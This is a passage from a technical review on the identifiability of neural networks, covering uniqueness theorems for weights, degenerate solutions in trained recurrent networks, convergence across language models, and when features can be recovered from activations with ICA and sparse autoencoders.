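Linear networks have much larger symmetries. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of linear hidden units. For example, an output of 3x₁ + x₂ could come from hidden units that carry x₁ and x₂, with outgoing weights of 3 and 1, or from units that carry x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with outgoing weights of 2 and 1. Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately rules out most such mixtures, which makes the weights easier to identify in principle.

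### Redundant units

When a network has more units than it needs, additional sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose two tanh units both have an incoming weight of 2 and a bias of 1. Their outgoing weights could be 1 and 2, or −10 and 13, because the function depends only on their sum, 3.

Two units with the same incoming weight and bias also cancel if their outgoing weights are opposite, such as 7 and −7, so the weight and bias they share can take any values without changing the output. The same is true of the incoming weight and bias of a single unit whose outgoing weight is zero. A unit with an incoming weight of zero adds only a constant, which a change in the next layer's bias can offset.

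ReLU units can be redundant in another way, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Two units with opposite incoming weights and biases can therefore combine into a straight line. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give the example

x = max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) + t,

which holds for every value of t. The network simply returns its input, so nothing in its output reveals where its two units switch.

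In another of their examples, two very different networks compute the same function:

max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 1.

Both networks' outputs fall to zero at x = 0, stay there until x = 1 and then rise. Between 0 and 1, both hidden units are inactive in the first network and active in the second. This ambiguity is more serious than a reordering of hidden units, because the two networks produce the same output with different hidden activity.

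Stock and Gribonval prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer is identifiable, up to reordering and rescaling, from its outputs on some bounded set of inputs if and only if it meets two conditions. First, no two units can be twins, meaning that the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. Second, when each unit's incoming weights are multiplied by its outgoing weights, the products must not add up to zero for any group of units. The last example fails the second condition, since −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0.

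### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Sussmann proved the first of these uniqueness theorems in 1992, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. If such a network has no redundant units, its function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips.

*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) explains why such results hold. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of tanh units that is constant for every input. Tanh curves with different slopes or positions cannot cancel one another, except for a curve and its mirror image. Each unit in one network must therefore match a unit in the other, up to a sign.

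The argument depends on the nonlinear function. Vlačić and Bölcskei give the counterexample of a clipped ReLU, ρ, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. It satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1),

so two units can replace one, and repeating the step gives networks with any number of units. In this case, the function does not even determine the size of the network.

In a network with many layers of tanh units, the input-output function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and all the weights and biases, up to the same two symmetries. Fefferman and Markel presented this theorem in 1993 in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, and Fefferman published the full proof in 1994 in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. The theorem assumes that no weight or bias is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. It also excludes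 certain simple fractions as ratios between a unit's outgoing weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never break these conditions.

The proof extends the network's output to complex inputs, where tanh goes to infinity at an evenly spaced series of points called poles. Fefferman and Markel use the function tanh(z/2). A first-layer unit with weight w and bias θ has poles at

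t = [(2m + 1)πi − θ] / w, for every whole number m.

The spacing between these poles gives the size of w, and their position then gives θ, up to a sign shared by both. In the second layer, infinitely many poles cluster around each pole of the first, and the third layer's poles cluster around those. Counting the levels of clustering gives the number of layers, and the pattern at each level gives that layer's weights.

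Excluding these fractions prevents one series from being mistaken for two. For instance, a series at the odd integers and a series at the even integers are together indistinguishable from a single series at all the integers.

Nobody could measure a network in this way, because calculating the values at complex inputs requires knowing the values at real inputs exactly. The theorem proves that the answer is unique but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

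Later results have relaxed the conditions. Vlačić and Bölcskei settled the general case for tanh networks, which Fefferman had left open. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and its successor, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026), cover deep networks without biases whose units apply a polynomial. The successor proves that, for almost every polynomial of high enough degree, the weights are identifiable up to reordering if and only if the network has no redundant units (two in the same layer with equal incoming weights) and no inactive units (those whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero).

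Brain circuits contain loops, which these layered networks lack. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), Albertini and Sontag proved that, under weak conditions, two continuous-time recurrent networks with the same input-output behaviour must have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to sign reversals. If all the neurons share the same nonlinear function, the behaviour essentially determines that function too.

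Non-uniqueness therefore has specific causes, such as redundant units, an unsuitable nonlinear function or incomplete knowledge of the outputs, and is not a general property of neural networks. Hidden units alone do not cause it, since these theorems hold even when every internal unit is hidden. The false line attractors that Qian and colleagues found in circuits with unrecorded neurons had other causes, including student models too simple to contain the true circuit.

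### Reading weights from the creases in a ReLU network

The graph of a ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces. With two inputs, it looks like a folded sheet of paper, with a crease wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Kording used these creases to work back to the weights, and showed that the output alone is often enough to identify the network's architecture, weights and biases.

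A network with three hidden units illustrates the idea. The first layer has two units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂),

and the second layer has one, which is also the output:

k = max(0, ½h₁ + h₂ − 1).

The first-layer units switch along the straight lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The second-layer unit switches where ½h₁ + h₂ = 1. To the left of x₁ = 0, h₁ is zero, so its crease is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. To the right, h₁ is positive and the crease slopes down along x₂ = 1 − ½x₁. At (2, 0), h₂ becomes zero and the crease turns straight down.

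Straight creases therefore come from the first layer, and bent creases come from later layers. The position of a straight crease gives the ratios of a first-layer unit's incoming weights and bias. The bend at x₁ = 0 gives a ratio of weights between the layers. The crease's slope changes from 0 to −½ there, so the connection from h₁ to k must be half as strong as the one from h₂.

The argument fails if a crease is invisible. In this example, the crease at x₁ = 0 appears only above x₂ = 1, because k is silent below that. A later layer can also hide a crease completely. Consider a network with one input, one unit in each of two layers and the output

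max(0, max(0, x + c) − 1 − c).

For any c above −1, this equals max(0, x − 1). The first unit switches at x = −c, but the second unit outputs zero there, so c does not affect the network's output.

According to Stock and Gribonval, Rolnick and Kording's method assumes that every switch changes the output's slope, and that each unit's crease is unbroken, extends without limit and crosses the creases of all units in earlier layers. Stock and Gribonval say that Rolnick and Kording regarded networks that break these assumptions as so rare that random weights would never produce one.

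More recent work shows that exceptions are not always rare. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct ReLU networks that are non-identifiable even though no unit can be removed. A continuous range of weights gives the same function, even after allowing for reordering and rescaling. This remains true after any small enough change to the weights, so random weights have a positive chance of being non-identifiable in this way.

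Grillo and Montúfar also prove the most general positive result for ReLU networks. If the input and every hidden layer are at least two units wide, some region of weight space contains only identifiable networks. Earlier proofs required layers that never widen from input to output, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input. The theorem does not establish how large the identifiable region is, so "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not weight settings.

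The theorem shows that the number of independent quantities the function can determine is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has a scale that can change without changing the function. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so its function can determine at most 10 independent quantities.

### Expand-and-Cluster

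Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, tested whether researchers can actually recover a teacher network's weights by training students to reproduce its outputs.

A student network with the same number of hidden units as the teacher usually fails to recover the teacher's weights. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden units, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero error, because training got stuck at imperfect solutions.

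Larger students are much easier to train, but they contain redundant units. Martinelli and colleagues build on a proof that a student can reach zero error only if it contains at least one copy of every teacher unit. The remaining units must be duplicates or belong to groups whose combined output is zero, constant or linear in the input.

Comparing several students separates the copies of the teacher's units from the rest. Suppose the teacher has a single unit, 3 tanh(2x + 1). One student might contain two copies of it, with outgoing weights of 1 and 2, and a cancelling pair with an incoming weight of 5 and a bias of −4. Another student might contain one copy and a cancelling group with an incoming weight of 0.3 and a bias of 6. Only the incoming weight of 2 and bias of 1 appear in both students, so these are probably the teacher's.

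Martinelli and colleagues apply this idea to networks with many units. They train several students, each typically with four times as many hidden units as the teacher. They remove differences of sign or scale that the units' symmetries allow, then group similar incoming weight vectors from all the students. They keep the large, tightly aligned groups, replace each with a single unit, and fine-tune the resulting network. For deeper networks, they recover the first hidden layer, train new students on its output, and repeat.

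The first test used 150 artificial teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2 to 8 hidden units. Martinelli and colleagues made the task difficult by giving many hidden units parallel boundaries. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 of the 150 teachers (79 per cent) with errors near the limit of numerical precision. They found the exact number of units for 111 of these and at most four extra units for the other seven. Teachers with many hidden units per input were the hardest to recover.

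The second test used teachers trained to classify small images, with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units. The abstract gives an overhead of less than 10 per cent, meaning that the recovered layer was at most that much larger than the teacher's. That was true of 10 of the 15 networks in the main comparison:

| Images | Networks tested | Overhead of 10% or less | Largest overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
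| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 6 | 12% (ReLU) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 4 | 1 | 28% (softplus, a smooth version of ReLU) |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 4 | 3 | 92% (ReLU) |

Even so, the recovered weight vectors pointed in nearly the right directions. The average mismatch corresponded to an angle of about half a degree for the best network and 10 degrees for the worst. The method also recovered a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 units each, although the recovered version had four extra units in the last hidden layer.

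Students recovered a digit classifier about as well from its responses to pictures of clothing as from its responses to its own training images, with an overhead of 11 per cent. But they needed the teacher's numerical score for every class, not just its final choice, which is all that many behavioural experiments on animals record.

These tests are good evidence that small trained networks can be identifiable in practice as well as in principle, but they do not show this for large networks. Martinelli and colleagues say that the computing needed to reach very low errors limits the method to small networks, and that they do not know how many inputs the method needs or which inputs are most informative.

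Agreement between students is useful evidence only if they could have disagreed. Expand-and-Cluster starts each student from different random weights, and when the teacher network is known, researchers can check the recovered weights directly against it.

### How the conditions differ in a brain

Both the theorems and the tests assume that the experimenter knows the equation each unit follows. Usually every unit applies the same function, and only the weights and biases are unknown. Real neurons vary in their conductances, and a model that allows each neuron its own unknown response can fit the same behaviour in many more ways.

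The uniqueness theorems also assume exact outputs. Suppose one network computes tanh(2x) + tanh(2.02x) and another computes 2 tanh(2.01x). The first network has no redundant units, so in principle its function determines its weights. But the two outputs never differ by more than about 0.00002. If each reading had a random error of 0.01, an experimenter would have to average nearly 300,000 readings at the most informative input just to reduce the error to the size of the difference. The first network's weights are structurally identifiable but practically non-identifiable, and a circuit with many similar neurons could have the same problem.

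Inputs that vary in too few directions also leave some weights undetermined, as in Biswas and Fitzgerald's analysis. Bürgin and colleagues show that this can happen even in networks designed to have no symmetries.

Limiting the range of inputs can have a similar effect. The function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has only one ReLU network with two hidden units, up to the usual symmetries, if the experimenter can test every x. Between −1 and 1, however, the network

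2 max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1

gives exactly the same outputs. An input of −2 distinguishes them, because the first network returns 2 and the second returns 1. An experimenter can give an artificial network any input, but can present an animal only with stimuli that its senses can detect, and has little control over what reaches a neuron deep in the brain.

Researchers can also test an artificial network without limit because its weights stay fixed, whereas an animal tires and its synapses can change during the experiment. Martinelli and colleagues list recurrent connections, noisy or unknown activations and unrecorded neurons among the obstacles to using their approach on brain circuits.

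Recording the hidden units would remove some of these difficulties. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that a finite number of inputs determines almost any network in a broad class exactly, with no reordering or sign ambiguities, if every activation is visible. The number needed is one more than the width of the widest input or hidden layer. For a layer with 30 inputs, each unit in the next layer has 30 weights and a bias, and 31 suitable inputs give 31 equations for these 31 unknowns.

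This proof requires a nonlinear function that never gives the same output for two different inputs, such as tanh, so it doesn't apply to ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input. It also requires exact activations from every unit, which no recording of a brain provides.

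## Networks that learn the same task in different ways

A task score measures only how close a network's outputs are to the right answers, on average, for the inputs researchers test. Two networks can therefore have the same score but compute different functions, in which case the uniqueness theorems do not imply that their weights match.

In this section, "mechanism" may mean a network's parameters, dynamics or algorithm, because networks that learn the same task can share one of these and differ in another.

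### Equal scores and equal functions

Suppose two networks receive a number at each time step and must output the total so far. Every training trial lasts three steps, and the numbers are never negative. One network uses a single ReLU unit that excites itself with a weight of 1, so it keeps its old value and adds each new input. The other uses a chain of three ReLU units. The first unit holds the current input, and each later unit copies the value the unit before it had one step earlier. The output is the sum of all three.

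Given the inputs 2, 0 and 0, both networks output 2 at every step. They agree on every possible training trial because the chain can hold three inputs at once. If the trial continues for a fourth step with an input of 0, the first network still outputs 2, but the chain outputs 0 because the 2 has moved off its end. The two networks are small versions of the line attractor and the feedforward chain that looked alike in Qian and colleagues' fitted models.

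Neither network has a redundant unit, since removing any unit would cause errors on the training trials. The networks can differ internally because the training trials do not determine the output on longer trials. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which assume that the output on longer trials is also known. The theorems also exclude redundant units, which networks larger than the task requires may have.

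Trained networks rarely produce exactly the same outputs on the training inputs either. If one network's output is always 0.1 too high and another's is always 0.1 too low, both have a mean squared error of 0.01.

Language models can even become less alike during training while their scores improve. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five copies of each of five models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, the copies' predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) diverged sharply, although each copy's error kept falling. Copies of the larger models then slowly became more alike, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they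 had been before training. Copies agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the".

Two models can both improve while their predictions become less alike. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", and two untrained models each give a probability of ¼ to each of four words: "cat", "dog" and two wrong ones. After some training, the first model gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the second gives the reverse. Each model's average error (its cross-entropy) has fallen from 2 bits to 1.13, but the divergence between the models has risen from 0 to 0.49 bits.

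### Comparing 3,400 recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks to find out what makes such differences larger or smaller. Each network's hidden activations h followed

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),

where x is the input, W holds the recurrent weights, U the input weights and b the biases. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random weights and stopped soon after the error reached a fixed threshold. The standard networks had 128 hidden units.

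| Task | What the network must do | Dynamics it typically learns |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Remember the last non-zero input on each channel | A stable state for each combination of values |
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was larger | Stable states that hold the size of the first pulse |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave at a given frequency | A repeating cycle for each frequency |
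| Path integration | Track a position from direction and speed | A continuous map of positions |

To compare behaviour, Huang and colleagues doubled the length of the trials (or, in delayed discrimination, the delay between the pulses) and calculated the standard deviation of the errors across the 50 networks. This kind of test would distinguish the self-exciting unit from the chain. But it compares only the size of the errors, so two networks that make equally large errors in different ways count as alike.

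To compare dynamics, they fitted a matrix A to each network's activity that predicts the next state from recent ones. The distance between networks 1 and 2 is

min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The minimum ignores differences that come only from the orientation of the activity. As a check, they split the activity of single networks in half and compared the halves, which gave distances about a tenth as large as those between networks.

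The distance between weights has a similar form. It is the smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all reorderings P of the hidden units.

Huang and colleagues then varied four factors:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
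| Penalties for sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

They made tasks harder by adding input and output channels. In delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delay or required the network to report the size as well as the sign of the difference between the pulses. The extra output produced additional line attractors. These results support Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's "contravariance principle" that fewer solutions can satisfy a harder task.

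Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal activity. When this degree is low, which is called lazy learning, the network mostly keeps its random initial features and makes small adjustments. Wider networks normally learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics less alike, so Huang and colleagues held feature learning constant when they varied network size.

With stronger feature learning, the networks' dynamics became more alike on the training task, but their behaviour on longer trials varied more. The average error on longer trials also rose in three of the four tasks, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Similar dynamics on the trials researchers study are therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour on other trials.

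The effects on dynamics and weights also appeared in networks trained to predict a chaotic system. Harder versions of the sine wave task had the same effects in networks with gated units, which control how much of their past activity they keep.

### Why the dynamics converge and the weights do not

Networks can have similar dynamics but very different weights because, when activity stays within a few patterns, the weights can change in many directions without affecting it, as in Biswas and Fitzgerald's analysis. This does not explain why the weights differ more on harder tasks, which would tend to use more patterns and so leave fewer of these directions.

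Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that good solutions to a harder task are more isolated, so training runs that start in different places end further apart. They base this mainly on earlier work on networks without loops.

The other reason is that harder tasks require more feature learning, which moves the weights further from their random starting values. Suppose two networks start 10 units apart and move in directions at right angles to each other and to the line between them. If each moves 1 unit, they end √(10² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 10.1 units apart. If each moves 10 units, they end 17.3 units apart. Huang and colleagues have better evidence for this explanation than for the first. The weights did move further on harder tasks, and strengthening feature learning without changing the task also made the networks' weights end further apart.

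Their weight measure may exaggerate the effect. Doubling every weight in both networks doubles the distance between them, so if harder tasks produce larger weights, some of the increase comes from scale alone. The measure also corrects for reordering units but not for flipping their signs, the other symmetry of tanh units, so two networks that compute the same function can have a nonzero distance.

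### Shared fixed points

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) had earlier found a similar split between what networks share and what they do not, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 random seeds for each combination of four architectures, two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

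They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. The networks clustered by architecture and nonlinear function. In one comparison, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high similarity score can therefore reflect how two networks are built rather than what they have learned.

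Maheswaranathan and colleagues then looked for fixed points, states that the dynamics leave unchanged or nearly so. On a flip-flop task with three channels, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, one for each combination of remembered values. Unstable fixed points between them directed activity towards one corner or another. The researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where the activity went. The resulting maps of transitions were very similar across architectures.

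The agreement was incomplete. The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the analysis excluded the less than 10 per cent of networks with an unusual number. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs, all the architectures formed approximate line attractors. However, gated networks spread the memory over many slow patterns, while the simplest networks used one.

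Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that properties shared by all architectures depend mainly on the task, so brain circuits that perform the same task should have them too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) weakens that argument. It describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear model could predict from that of the earlier networks. The later networks still performed the tasks, but they stored information in constantly changing activity instead of fixed points, and some did better under difficult new conditions. Standard training therefore commonly produces fixed points, but these tasks do not require them.

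### Whether language models converge

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained networks learn similar features and circuits. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

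In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. For measures based on all the distances between inputs, the score for unrelated activations grows with the number of units. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match improves by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling one model's inputs, so that its activations no longer matched the other's, and then corrected the scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

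Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers turned a trend with model size of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question, and that studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. For example, stretching large distances more than small ones leaves every input's neighbours the same but lowers a score based on the distances themselves.

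Even a high similarity score can arise without learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more alike (0.864 on a scale where 1 is identical) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared architecture.

Some evidence for shared features comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one such set for four language models from different families, and each model had its own translation into and out of the set. The shared set explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in activations as four separate sets did. But the training procedure rewards sharing, and they claim only that a common set can be learned for these four models. A related method can exaggerate the overlap. In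 *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), some of the features classified as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds also find partly different features, so finding different features in two models may not reflect a difference between the models.

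Individual components are less consistent. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. They retrained small models up to 50 times each and matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other copies. In an eight-layer model, matched heads had an average similarity of almost 1 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add their outputs, was much more stable. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than their neighbours did.

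### One algorithm or two

The best-studied test of whether networks learn the same algorithm is addition on a circle. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number n. With n = 12, as on a clock face, 10 + 5 gives 3.

Researchers had identified two algorithms in trained networks, Clock and Pizza. Both place the numbers round a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The Clock adds these angles to get 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, the position of 3. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two points, which lies in the direction of 225 degrees from the centre. Doubling that angle also gives 450 degrees. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the network needs other circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

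McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each hidden unit responds to a group of possible answers, and the network finds the answer that the active groups share. For example, 3 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and 0 when divided by 3. The groups in trained networks are looser and contain numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in two kinds of network with one to four layers, including networks of both the Clock and the Pizza type.

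Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The abstract description is enough to explain how they find the answer, but not to predict what happens if a researcher replaces a Clock network's angle sum with a Pizza network's midpoint.

### Training as prior knowledge

Researchers who know how a network was trained can often guess a good deal about its mechanism before looking inside. Each random seed produces one network, so an architecture, dataset and learning rule together define a distribution over networks. Some mechanisms that fit the task are much more likely than others under this distribution, so it acts like the prior in Bayes' rule.

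The training data, architecture and learning rule each affect which of the two running-total solutions a network learns. Adding four-step trials to the training data rules out the chain of three units, though not a chain of four. If the architecture has only one hidden unit, the self-exciting solution is the only one possible, apart from rescaled versions of it. A learning rule that penalises the total size of the weights also favours that solution, because its three weights of 1 add up to 3, while the six weights of the three-unit chain add up to at least 5 however its units are rescaled.

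Larger networks show similar effects. Bali and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, made attention heads substantially more consistent between copies. Shi and colleagues proved a related result for a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. As in other linear networks, the task does not determine how the hidden units are mixed, so the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances. But several of their predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

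This prior can mislead neuroscientists. If 50 artificial networks use the same mechanism because they share a learning rule, that is poor evidence that a brain that learned differently uses it too. The evidence would be more convincing if the mechanism also appeared in networks with different architectures and learning rules, including networks trained specifically to avoid it.

Even a fixed training procedure can produce several mechanisms. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions, although their outputs were the same during training. The solutions fell into a few classes with different dynamics. Activity recorded on the training stimuli partly predicted a network's class, so recordings can narrow the possibilities further than the task and training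 procedure alone.

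## Recovering features from activations

Recorded activity can help distinguish networks that perform a task equally well, and researchers can record all of it in an artificial network. But the activations alone don't explain how the network works, because a single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for other variables, called features, that are easier to understand. They usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the activity on any input is a weighted sum of these directions.

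In this section, "mechanism" means the algorithm, because researchers hope that the features are the quantities the network computes with.

### Why activations alone do not determine features

Let h be the list of activations on one input, z the strengths of the features, and D a matrix whose columns are the features' directions. The linear model is h = Dz. For any invertible matrix A,

h = Dz = (DA⁻¹)(Az),

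so the directions DA⁻¹ with the strengths Az fit every activation equally well. For example, two units with activations of 5 and 1 could reflect strengths of 5 and 1 along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or strengths of 3 and 2 along (1, 1) and (1, −1). This non-identifiability is structural.

Assumptions about the strengths can rule out some of the alternatives. Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, which are independent and each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Any alternative pair must also be uncorrelated with variances of 1, which leaves only rotations and reflections, the same freedom that covariances leave in the weights of a brain circuit. If both features are Gaussian, independence rules out nothing more. Their joint density is

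(1/2π) exp[−(z₁² + z₂²)/2],

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the data is a round cloud with no visible axes. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1.

Suppose instead that each feature is zero on 90 per cent of inputs. Both features are then zero on 81 per cent of inputs, exactly one is active on 18 per cent, and both are active on 1 per cent. The plot becomes a cross whose arms lie along the true axes. The rotated variables are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. Both are non-zero on the same 19 per cent of inputs, whereas independent variables that were each non-zero that often would both be non-zero on only 3.6 per cent.

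### Assumptions that make the answer unique

Independent component analysis (ICA) makes use of this difference. In 1994, Pierre Comon proved that a linear mixture of independent sources determines the sources up to order, sign and scale, as long as no more than one of them is Gaussian. One way to find them is to measure the kurtosis, which for a variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is the average of its fourth power. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable. For the two sparse features, if their non-zero values are Gaussian, the kurtosis along a direction at angle θ to the first axis is

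3 + 27(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The kurtosis is 30 along either true feature axis and falls to 16.5 halfway between them, so rotating until it peaks recovers the features. For two Gaussian features, the kurtosis is 3 in every direction, so it can't be used to identify their axes.

Basic ICA requires at least as many activations as sources. Many interpretability researchers think that language models represent far more features than they have units, which is possible if only a few features are active at once. When features outnumber units, even knowing D may not be enough to work out z. Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activations (1, 1) could come from the first two features, each at strength 1, or from the third alone, at strength 1.41.

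Dictionary learning looks for directions that allow a sparse description, and deals with this by assuming that at most m features are active on any input. The strengths are then unique if every set of 2m directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two different descriptions gave the same activations, their difference would combine at most 2m directions into zero, which is impossible if those directions are linearly independent. In the example, the strengths are unique if only one feature can be active at a time, but not if two can. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking whether every such set is independent is computationally intractable for a large dictionary.

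When the directions are unknown too, the data must also contain enough different combinations of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem that guarantees unique directions, up to order and scale, from a particular set of examples. If m features are active in each example, the set contains m times the square of the number of ways to choose m features from the total. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, a realistic size for a language model, the number has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a simulation of the 16-feature case, Song and colleagues recovered the true directions almost exactly from 50,000 examples. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result that applies even when the number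 of features is unknown. In that case, the result identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data.

All these results assume that the features combine linearly. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered data that could be any function of the underlying factors. They proved that, without further assumptions about both the data and the model, no method can find a disentangled representation, in which each variable tracks one factor, such as an object's size or colour.

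To see why, take two independent factors with any continuous distributions. Stretch each one so that it becomes a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the originals, but each depends on both of the original factors. A method that uses only the data cannot determine which pair is the true one, even if the factors are non-Gaussian.

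Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. Their theorem does not rule out success on data with a helpful structure, but it means any success depends on assumptions, which researchers should state.

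Knowing one more variable, such as the experimental condition, can make it possible to recover features uniquely. Suppose two independent Gaussian features have variances of 1 and 1 in one condition and 4 and 1 in another. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives variables that are independent in the first condition but have a covariance of 1.5 in the second. Only the true axes give independent variables in both. Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues have proved nonlinear versions of this result, in which the extra variable might be the time of each observation.

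| Assumptions about the features | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Linear mixture only | Any invertible mixing |
| Linear, independent, Gaussian, equal variance | Any rotation or reflection |
| Linear, independent, at most one Gaussian | Order, sign and scale |
| Linear and sparse, with suitable directions and varied data | Order, sign and scale |
| Nonlinear and independent | Infinitely many complete mixtures |
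| Nonlinear, with distributions that vary enough with a known extra variable | Order, and a separate stretching of each feature |

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical dictionary learning searches for the best strengths separately for each input, which is too slow for the billions of activations that researchers collect from language models. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network to calculate the strengths in one step:

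z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder (W and b) turns activations into strengths, and the decoder (D and c) uses the strengths to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of the activations. Training minimises the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

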